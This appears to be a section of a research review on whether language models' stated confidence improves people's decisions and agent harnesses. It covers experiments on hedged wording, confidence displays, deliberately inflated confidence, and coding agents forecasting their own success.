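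The clearest case of a missing signal comes from agents early in a run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two software tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor that uses only these success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 across all twenty runs, but it cannot distinguish the runs that will fail from those that will succeed within either task. When the researchers compared runs of the same task by the same model, early predictors, including probes on the model's activations, had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. The signal grew stronger later in the run.

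If the fault lies in how the model expresses its confidence, the woman with the painkiller has the most to gain from better training, because she depends on what the model writes. An engineer running an open model can already use its internal signals, but one whose provider returns only text would also benefit from the training. Training could also change how an agent behaves. When Kumaran shifted Gemma 4's activations along a direction linked to stated confidence, the model changed how often it withdrew its answers. But *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) warns that being able to read a model's internal state does not guarantee being able to predict its behaviour, so a developer would have to test whether an agent that states its confidence better also stops at better times.

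If the model has no internal confidence signal, training it to report one helps neither user. Both then need evidence from outside the model. The woman can ask her pharmacist, and the coding agent can run tests on its patch.

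## Experiments on how people use a model's stated confidence

Better training may give the woman with the painkiller a more accurate confidence figure, but the figure helps her only if it improves her decision. Experimenters can test whether confidence cues improve decisions by giving people the same advice with and without a cue and comparing what they decide.

### How the experiments work

In the usual design, people answer a question alone, see an AI's answer, and then decide whether to change their own. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked participants to place a pointer on a scale between two possible answers, such as two cities where a photograph might have been taken. Placing the pointer closer to one end showed more confidence in that answer. Participants then saw the AI's position on the same scale and could move their pointer. They earned money for being confident in a right answer and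 lost money for being confident in a wrong one.

Many experiments with language models don't ask people for their own answer before showing them the model's reply. This is closer to how people use a chatbot, but researchers can't tell whether someone who agrees with the model changed her mind or already held that view.

Researchers measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is self-reported, usually on a five-point scale. Agreement is how often participants' final answers match the AI's, and accuracy is how often participants' final answers are right. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting its answer when it is wrong.

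Suppose an AI answers eight yes-or-no questions and gets four right. Someone who accepts every answer (100% agreement) and someone who rejects every answer (0% agreement) both score four, and neither relies on the AI appropriately. A cue that changes how often people agree with the AI therefore does not necessarily help them.

### Hedges in words

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that a confidence cue can improve decisions. In a preregistered experiment, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a language model. When the model hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because they accepted fewer of the model's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

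Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers should test their exact wording on users, though this result doesn't establish that impersonal hedges have no effect.

Small differences in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer introduced by each of many phrases. A selection of the results shows the range.

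| Phrase before the answer | Share of people who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All these figures are multiples of 4%, so each may rest on only about 25 judgments, which makes the exact order of similar phrases unreliable. The difference between the first phrase and the last is too large to be due to chance.

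These rates show roughly how much well-chosen phrases could help. In the earlier example of a hundred questions, half the answers were 95% likely to be right, half were 45% likely, and each error lost four points. Following only the better half gained 37.5 points. If the model introduced the better answers with "I'm sure it's" and the others with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", people would follow 44 of the better answers, gaining 33 points, and two of the others, losing 3.5. The net gain of 29.5 points is almost four-fifths of the possible 37.5.

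If the model introduced the doubtful answers with "I'm pretty sure it's" instead, 26 people would follow them and the total would fall to −12.5. The calculation assumes that people would react to medical advice as they did in that experiment, which they may not. But it suggests that blunt wording can preserve most of the benefit for the reader, and that a slightly softer phrase can eliminate it.

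### What readers infer from an ordinary explanation

Most chatbot replies contain no confidence figure, so readers judge an answer from the explanation that comes with it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate these judgments are in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Across two main experiments, 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers computed from its token probabilities.

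The following results are for the 122 people who saw the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model and type of question | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did better than chance (0.5), but their margin over chance was only a third to two-fifths of the margin achieved by the models' own confidence. They also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This was partly because the researchers had chosen questions to cover all levels of model confidence, so doubtful answers were much more common than readers might have expected.

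In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each response began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Readers were more confident when the response expressed more certainty, but also when the explanation was longer, even though longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A long explanation may therefore offset some of the effect of a model's stated uncertainty.

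The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to how confident the model was. To estimate the effect of wording that matches the model's confidence, they reanalyzed the data using only the cases where the phrase happened to match. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, than estimates based on ordinary explanations. This is weaker evidence than a new experiment would give, because no reader used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

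Yet the readers' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, even in the matched cases. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most readers had no specialist knowledge and had to pick one of the four options, so knowing that the model's answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one.

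The woman with the painkiller can call a pharmacist. The threshold rule assumes that she has an alternative like this, but the participants had none. The experiment shows that a model can convey better-calibrated confidence to a reader without improving her answers, but it probably understates the value of that confidence to someone who can get help.

### Scores, diagrams and highlighted words

A single confidence figure for a long reply can hide which sentences are doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed cues help. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. Participants could open links in the reply or search the web before deciding.

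Everyone read the same replies, but each group of 48 saw a different cue or none. One group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole reply. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the main claim, with a score for each. A third saw uncertain words, identified from token probabilities, shaded red.

| Cue | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
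|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the reply | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading the words raised people's overall agreement with the answers from 67% to 73%, the only significant change in agreement. But agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so people were no more accurate. Perhaps they took the unshaded words as confirmed. Some of the shading may also have marked doubt about phrasing rather than fact.

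People who saw the diagram searched the web to check the AI's answers to 25% of the questions, compared with 34% in the group without a cue, and they clicked fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues see a risk that people will rely on the model and its uncertainty scores instead of checking facts independently. But the people who saw the diagram searched for 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and only 16% of those it got right. They may have avoided some unnecessary searches, although this did not make them more accurate either.

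The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail because the three cues also differed in how the researchers measured and displayed uncertainty. The researchers also deliberately kept cases where the model was overconfident, since real products would have the same fault. The accuracy results therefore apply to cues based on imperfect confidence estimates, and better estimates might have improved accuracy.

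### Confidence labels and general warnings

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, assigned confidence cues at random, which shows how much people respond to a cue regardless of its quality. Each of 5,151 American adults who use AI saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw no cue or only sources, while the others saw a cue expressing high or low confidence, such as a label or a figure of 85% or 30%.

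On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, participants gave answers with a high-confidence cue an average of 3.77 and those with a low-confidence cue 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. They also gave right answers an average of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. An arbitrary cue therefore influenced people about as much as the answer's correctness, and neither influenced them much. Stating confidence as 85% or 30% had no reliably larger effect than stating it as "high" or "low".

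Interviews with eight AI users suggest one reason for the weak response. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the reply that was accurate, or how closely the reply followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. A calibrated 85% would give her a reason to skip a check that another user might make.

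In a separate survey of 1,000 people, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot is not confident in its health advice. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways respondents checked an answer. They more often looked for information elsewhere or reviewed the sources the chatbot gave.

At the end of the main experiment, the researchers told participants whether the answer was right. Correctness then had a very large effect on trust, but the type of cue had no significant effect. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence cue and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues conclude that a confident error damages trust more than a hesitant right answer does. They measured only opinions about one screenshot, so their results can't show whether anyone would have taken the wrong dose.

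Chat services also carry general warnings that AI can make mistakes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more detailed warnings would help people who use chatbots for health information. In a preregistered experiment with 500 people, 116 saw only the general warning. The other 384 read cards that each described a risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it.

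The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. They did not significantly change how confident people were about when to rely on a chatbot (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without). Many participants commented that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

A general warning may correct excessive trust, but like a model that gives every answer 60% confidence, it doesn't help a reader decide which answer to check. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people made better decisions, and their measure of confidence is hard to interpret. Among those who saw only the usual sentence, the people who knew least about language models were the most confident about when to rely on them, so it could be an improvement if the cards made such people less confident.

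### Advice that is deliberately overconfident

In an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, exaggerated confidence improved people's final answers. This result challenges the assumption behind the findings above that a more accurate confidence figure is better for the reader.

The researchers first collected thousands of responses to advice and used them to train a model of how people react. The model predicts whether a person will move her pointer and then, if she does, how far. Across four tasks, people were right about 69% of the time on their own and 76% after seeing the advice. Although they knew the advice was about 80% accurate, they used it too little.

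The researchers then searched for a way of changing the displayed confidence that would make the predicted final answers as good as possible. If p is the AI's original confidence in its preferred answer, its log-odds are A = ln(p / (1 − p)), and the displayed confidence is

1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β)).

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the figure unchanged. With α = 1 and β = 1, an original 60% becomes 80%, 90% becomes 96%, and no figure falls below 73%. The researchers used a large β, so even advice with an original figure near 50% looked fairly confident. This damages only calibration, because the answers keep the same order when ranked by confidence.

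In the main test, 50 Americans did each task and saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggerating the confidence raised accuracy on nearly all the tasks. The researchers then tested two of the tasks on people in the United Kingdom, again with 50 per task. Their final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with exaggerated confidence, and they changed their responses 14 percentage points more often. The gain in accuracy was 8.5 points for identifying the period of a painting and 1.7 for identifying a city. Across both countries, the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

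More confident figures helped because they led more people to use the advice. On the two British tasks the advice was right 90% and 87% of the time, whereas people in the original American sample were right 64% and 71% of the time on their own. Almost anything that made people follow the advice more often would therefore have helped.

The benefit of exaggeration also depends on how accurate the advice is. In the researchers' simulations, exaggeration improved final accuracy by 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time, 1.9 points at 79% and only 0.7 at 75%. If the advice were less accurate than readers, pushing them to follow it would presumably do harm. The model of human behaviour also predicted that people would be most likely to change their response when the advice was confident and wrong.

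The samples were also small. If the British participants split evenly, each version of each task had only about 25 people. Because the advice was really an average of human answers, the experiment did not test whether people would react the same way to a language model's explanations.

Exaggerating confidence misleads people, as the researchers acknowledge, and it also removes information that some people need. A person with much more to lose from an error can't tell a real 96% from an inflated one, so she can't apply a stricter threshold. The benefit may also fade. Participants received no feedback on individual answers, so they never discovered that the AI was sometimes confidently wrong. Warren and colleagues found that such discoveries reduced trust, and people who stopped trusting the figures might use the advice even less than before.

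The result shows that the best confidence figure to give a reader depends on how she misuses it. Vodrahalli's participants underused good advice, so exaggerated confidence helped them. Readers of chatbot explanations seem more likely to rely on advice too much. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, they accepted most answers from models that were right only about half the time. Inflated confidence would probably worsen this overreliance, and the improvement that Kim and colleagues found with hedges is consistent with this.

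### People with AI compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, to test whether people working with an AI do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. They should if people use confidence well, because they would then follow the AI where it is strong and rely on themselves where it is weak.

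They express each result as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

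| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. For example, a person who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI.

Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into studying such displays. The evidence is too limited to support that suggestion. The analysis compared different experiments, which also varied in their tasks and participants, and it recorded only whether confidence was displayed, not how accurate the figures were. The effects of helpful figures in one experiment and misleading ones in another could cancel out.

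Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results cover the second comparison, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents carried out the whole review, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

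Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people add most when they do what they are good at instead of judging every one of the AI's answers.

### How much of a better figure reaches the decision

None of these experiments tested the question directly by giving two groups confidence figures from the same language model, accurate for one group and poor for the other, and then scoring their decisions. The card-guessing experiment by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez came closest and found a gain of about two percentage points, but its original figures were already calibrated.

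The share of the benefit that remains when people read a model's confidence must therefore vary widely. With an ordinary explanation, readers recovered roughly a third of the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. By the rough calculation above, a blunt phrase that matches the model's confidence might preserve most of the benefit. But when people had no better answer available, improvements in their confidence did not make them more accurate. A harness that compares the same confidence figure with a threshold loses no information in reading it.

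Motivated readers may use a model's stated confidence better than these experiments suggest. Many of the participants were paid online workers, and in the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, such workers benefited less from AI than other people did. The woman with the painkiller cares about the result and has a pharmacist to ask. A plain "I'm not sure" about this particular answer could help her considerably if she takes it as a reason to call the pharmacist.

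## Experiments on whether agents can predict their own success

A harness needs an accurate confidence figure to make good decisions, and an agent's figure has to cover the whole task. Fixing a software bug can take dozens of commands, and the agent may make a mistake and then correct it, so its chance of success depends partly on steps it has not yet taken.

An engineer can ask for this forecast before, during or after the work. It could help her decide whether to give the agent the task, whether to let it continue, and whether to accept the patch without reading it. In several experiments, forecasts did not improve as the agent learned more about the task, though they ought to.

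### Forecasts before the work starts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) started with single-step tasks. They showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and asked each model how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that a later failure would have very serious consequences. The models then attempted the problems in a separate run. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could otherwise have solved a problem before making the forecast.

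Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which problems they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling which problems they would solve. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, though several of their models did this better than most Claude models, as measured by AUROC.

Newer models can be overconfident on much harder work too, as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was about the open conjectures it chose.

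### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

A model's overconfidence does harm only if the model acts on it. To test whether models do, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each to solve one BigCodeBench problem. A correct solution earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model estimated its chance of success and gave its decision in the same reply, and it could see its earlier contracts and their results.

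The researchers used 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and later adjusted the problems slightly for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They arranged these in all 512 possible patterns of nine solvable or unsolvable problems, so half of the contracts were winnable. A model would earn nothing on average by accepting every contract or by declining every contract, while perfect foresight would earn it 50 cents per contract. Leaving out the other 676 problems, on which the models had differed, probably made the choices easier than they would be in ordinary work.

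The prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, but every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 accepted almost as many contracts at the end as at the start, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth, and its profit rose.

The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They got only slightly better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model accepts a hundred contracts and breaks even. If it accepts only fifty, and its weak sense of difficulty helps it choose thirty that it can win, it earns $10. An engineer could get the same benefit by raising the threshold for accepting contracts in the harness.

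The models' choices were consistent with their forecasts. At each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues found the forecast threshold that best separated the contracts each model accepted from those it declined, and these thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. They conclude that the models decided roughly rationally given their estimates, and that the estimates were the problem. This is encouraging for efforts to improve agents through better calibration, but the models wrote each forecast immediately before the decision, which may have made the two agree more than they otherwise would. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found models that reported doubt and then answered anyway.

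Barkan and colleagues also used the thresholds to calculate how much each model valued money, and found that every model preferred more money to less. This adds no evidence of rationality, because the algebra gives the same result for any thresholds between 0% and 100%.

The threshold rule sets the cut-off for these contracts at 50%. The models generally used a higher cut-off, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion. However, an agent correcting for its own overconfidence would also use a higher cut-off, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

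### Forecasts during the work

Barkan and colleagues then tested OpenAI and Claude models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects. A model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each one it estimated the probability that it would eventually fix the bug. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that they were evaluating the accuracy of its forecasts, not whether it succeeded.

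The researchers expected the forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Instead, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. At first, the Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve, which improved their discrimination. But their confidence also rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, until their AUROC was lower than after the first tool call. Most OpenAI models got better at discriminating. Reasoning models were no less overconfident than the others and no better at discriminating.

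Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used harder tasks and two agents running on the same model. One agent attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. The other could read the code but not run it, and estimated the first agent's chance of success before, during and after each attempt. The table shows the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

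| Time of forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After, with an ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
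| After, with a search for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Confidence fell during these attempts, whereas it rose for the Sonnet models in the earlier experiment. Perhaps a model loses confidence more easily when it watches another agent struggle than when it does the work itself, but the tasks and prompts also differed.

The fall brought the average forecasts closer to the actual success rates, but confidence fell by similar amounts on successful and failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). A harness that stopped an agent whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have been about as likely to end a successful attempt as a failed one. Gemini 3 Pro is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

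Mid-task forecasts may be weak because agents change their plans. *Last Step Matters* tested five open models, including Kimi K2.6 and two versions of Qwen3.5, on difficult questions that they answered by searching the web. The average AUROC of their stated confidence was about 0.60 halfway through the task, still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through, and 0.85 at the end. Combining stated confidence with token probabilities did not improve the early forecasts.

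On one set of questions, the agents abandoned their line of search an average of 8.5 times per attempt. In one example, an agent looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador stated confidence of 55% to 70% during its first four searches. It changed its line of search twice before finding the right man, so its early confidence, which applied to the lines it dropped, gave little indication of the result. Confidence stated after the last change was a much better guide to whether the answer would be right.

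Coding agents gave more useful forecasts midway. On command-line tasks, forecasts by GLM-4.7 and two Qwen3.5 models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. The researchers suggest that this is because commands change files and so commit an agent to its approach, whereas a web search doesn't change anything. The agents changed direction less often on these tasks, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

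### Reviews of finished work

In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, all three models had a lower AUROC when they forecast success after an ordinary review of the finished patch than when they did so before the attempt. The researchers suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. For example, before one attempt, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer found the patch's logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

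The pattern is suggestive, but the differences are too small to be conclusive with so few tasks. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. No model solved more than 35 tasks.

In contrast, *Last Step Matters* found that confidence was most informative at the end, including on command-line tasks, where the final AUROC was 0.79 to 0.87. Those agents had run commands and seen the results, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewing agents could only read. If that explains the difference, engineers should let a reviewing agent run tests before asking for its confidence.

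Overconfidence also fell for all three models when Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate. For one failed patch, which added a missing identifier to a list, the ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that another function would still leave the identifier out of the results, and estimated 25%. Across all the failed patches, the share of forecasts at 70% or above fell from 72% to 45%. Looking for bugs roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

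A second opinion from another model is of limited use. On 87% of the tasks, the three models agreed before the attempts on whether the agent would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Bias towards their own work does not explain the overconfidence. On a sample of 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, and both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

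Some of the overconfidence may come from the benchmarks. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) notes that tests for coding agents often check for properties that the task description never mentions, so a patch can do everything the description asks and still fail. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap between a forecast of 77% and a success rate of 22%.

### Why recalibration leaves little to act on

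For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting prompt lowered forecasts about as much on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points). Kaddour and colleagues corrected the forecasts much better without a new prompt, by fitting a curve that maps the ordinary reviewer's forecasts to observed success rates. This reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but the curve keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58.

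When an agent succeeds 35% of the time and its forecasts separate successes from failures this poorly, calibrated forecasts have to stay near 35%. Suppose the reviewer's scores for good and bad patches follow two bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.58. After recalibration, nine in ten forecasts would lie between about 25% and 46%. Only about one forecast in seventy would exceed 50%, and practically none would exceed 80%.

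The harness would therefore send almost every patch to an engineer, which it could also do based only on the agent's 35% success rate. Recalibration is still worthwhile because it stops the harness from accepting bad patches with inflated forecasts. But if the AUROC were 0.85 with the same success rate, about ten patches in a hundred would exceed the 80% threshold, and about nine of those would work. The engineer would have fewer patches to review.

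This limits the agent's advantage over a human reader. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read ordinary explanations missed most of a good signal. A harness using the ordinary reviews of GPT-5.2-Codex's patches would lose none of the signal in them, but that signal is about as weak as the one those readers ended up with.

Searching for bugs lowered Gemini 3 Pro's and Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts more on failed patches than on successful ones, so it may have added real information, but the difference was not statistically significant for either model. All three models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may review patches better.

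### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated task

An engineer might instead ask an agent for its confidence in each step, then multiply the figures to estimate its chance of completing the task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, explain why this estimate can be wrong even if the agent is perfectly calibrated on every step.

Suppose a task succeeds only if both of its steps do, and each step succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts. If the same 10 attempts fail at both steps, the other 90 succeed. If no attempt fails at both steps, 20 fail and 80 succeed. If the errors are independent, an average of one attempt fails at both steps, so 81 succeed on average. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 gives the right answer only when the errors are independent.

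In general, if the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two steps each succeed with probability 0.9, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their successes. The possible range widens as tasks get longer. For ten steps at 0.9 each, multiplying the probabilities gives 35%, but the true probability could be as high as 90%, if the same attempts fail at every step, or as low as zero, if every attempt fails at exactly one step.

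Lin and colleagues measured how an agent's errors cluster within attempts in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent does chores through text commands. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the actual success rates of the first twenty steps gives 49%, but the agent got all twenty right in 62% of attempts. Its errors tended to fall in the same attempts, so multiplying the rates underestimated how often it would get every step right.

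Multiplying a model's confidence in each step can instead worsen calibration when those confidence figures are too high. Lin and colleagues also had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers, and rose to between 0.36 and 0.53 when they multiplied its confidence figures to predict whether it would get the whole chain right.

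Multiplying the confidence in each step also assumes that one wrong step ruins the task, whereas agents can recover. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence in its first mistaken action averaged 86%. It recovered from the mistake in 60% of those attempts but completed the task in only 10%, apparently because recovering used up too many of its fifty steps. Engineers therefore need a forecast for the whole task, and have to check it against the outcomes of whole tasks.

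### A baseline that knows only the step number

Lin and colleagues propose trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (ECE) as a metric for an agent's forecasts of its own success. The agent forecasts its success at several checkpoints, for example after every step. The metric pairs each forecast with the final outcome of that attempt and computes ECE over all the pairs.

One overall figure can hide large errors that cancel out. Qwen2.5-32B took up to six steps to answer each of 300 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several articles. Its overall checkpoint error was 0.125, but its forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibrating all the forecasts with a single curve reduced the error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Using forecasts to catch failing attempts requires them to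 be accurate at that late stage, so an engineer should check calibration at each step.

On 28 August 2026, the researchers gave the same questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro. It answered more of them correctly (72%, compared with 66%), but its checkpoint error was twice as large (0.248). Its forecasts were too high at every step.

The researchers also compared the forecasts with a simple baseline that used the results of other attempts to estimate the chance of success from the step number alone.

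| Model and task | Forecast AUROC | Step-number AUROC | Forecast checkpoint error | Step-number checkpoint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

The step number is informative in ALFWorld because successful attempts tend to finish early. An agent still working at step 40 has probably gone wrong, and a harness can track the step number without querying the agent. Llama's forecasts were worse than chance because it tended to be more confident in the attempts that failed. Recalibration reduced its checkpoint error to less than 0.001 by giving nearly every forecast the same low value, so the forecasts were calibrated but useless for telling which attempts would succeed.

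On HotpotQA, the difference in AUROC between Qwen's forecasts and the step number was too small to be reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts ranked its attempts significantly better than the step number, which had an AUROC of 0.495 because most of Gemini's attempts were short. So stated confidence adds information, but not consistently. The ALFWorld models are small, and the only leading model in the comparison was tested on a short task, so the results don't show how well leading models forecast their success on long tasks.

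### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A forecast can predict success better than the step number does and still reflect only the difficulty of the task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) distinguishes tracking difficulty from recognising that a particular attempt is going badly. One test compares average confidence across different tasks. Another compares confidence in successful and failed attempts at the same task, so difficulty can't explain a difference. A stricter version also compares the attempts at the same step, so the step number can't explain it either.

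Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast at every step whether it would succeed at the task, using the Brier score to reward forecasts that matched the final outcome. In an initial stage, the model learned from recorded attempts in ALFWorld, TextWorld (a set of text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop).

| Source of forecast | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
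| Trained model | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and length of output only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |

These AUROC figures are a large improvement, but the trained model beat the simple predictor only in WebShop. Training did add some information beyond step number and output length. After Hathidara removed the part of the forecasts that those two could explain, the trained model's AUROC was 0.63 to 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for the untrained model.

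Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld. This cut its ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although there was some early signal in TextWorld. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues likewise found that early predictors were barely better than chance at comparing attempts at the same task.

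Knowing which tasks are hard would help an engineer decide which ones to give the agent, but not when to abandon one attempt and start another.

She may also be able to estimate difficulty without asking the agent. Ge and colleagues adapt a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. They give each agent an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and calculate

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

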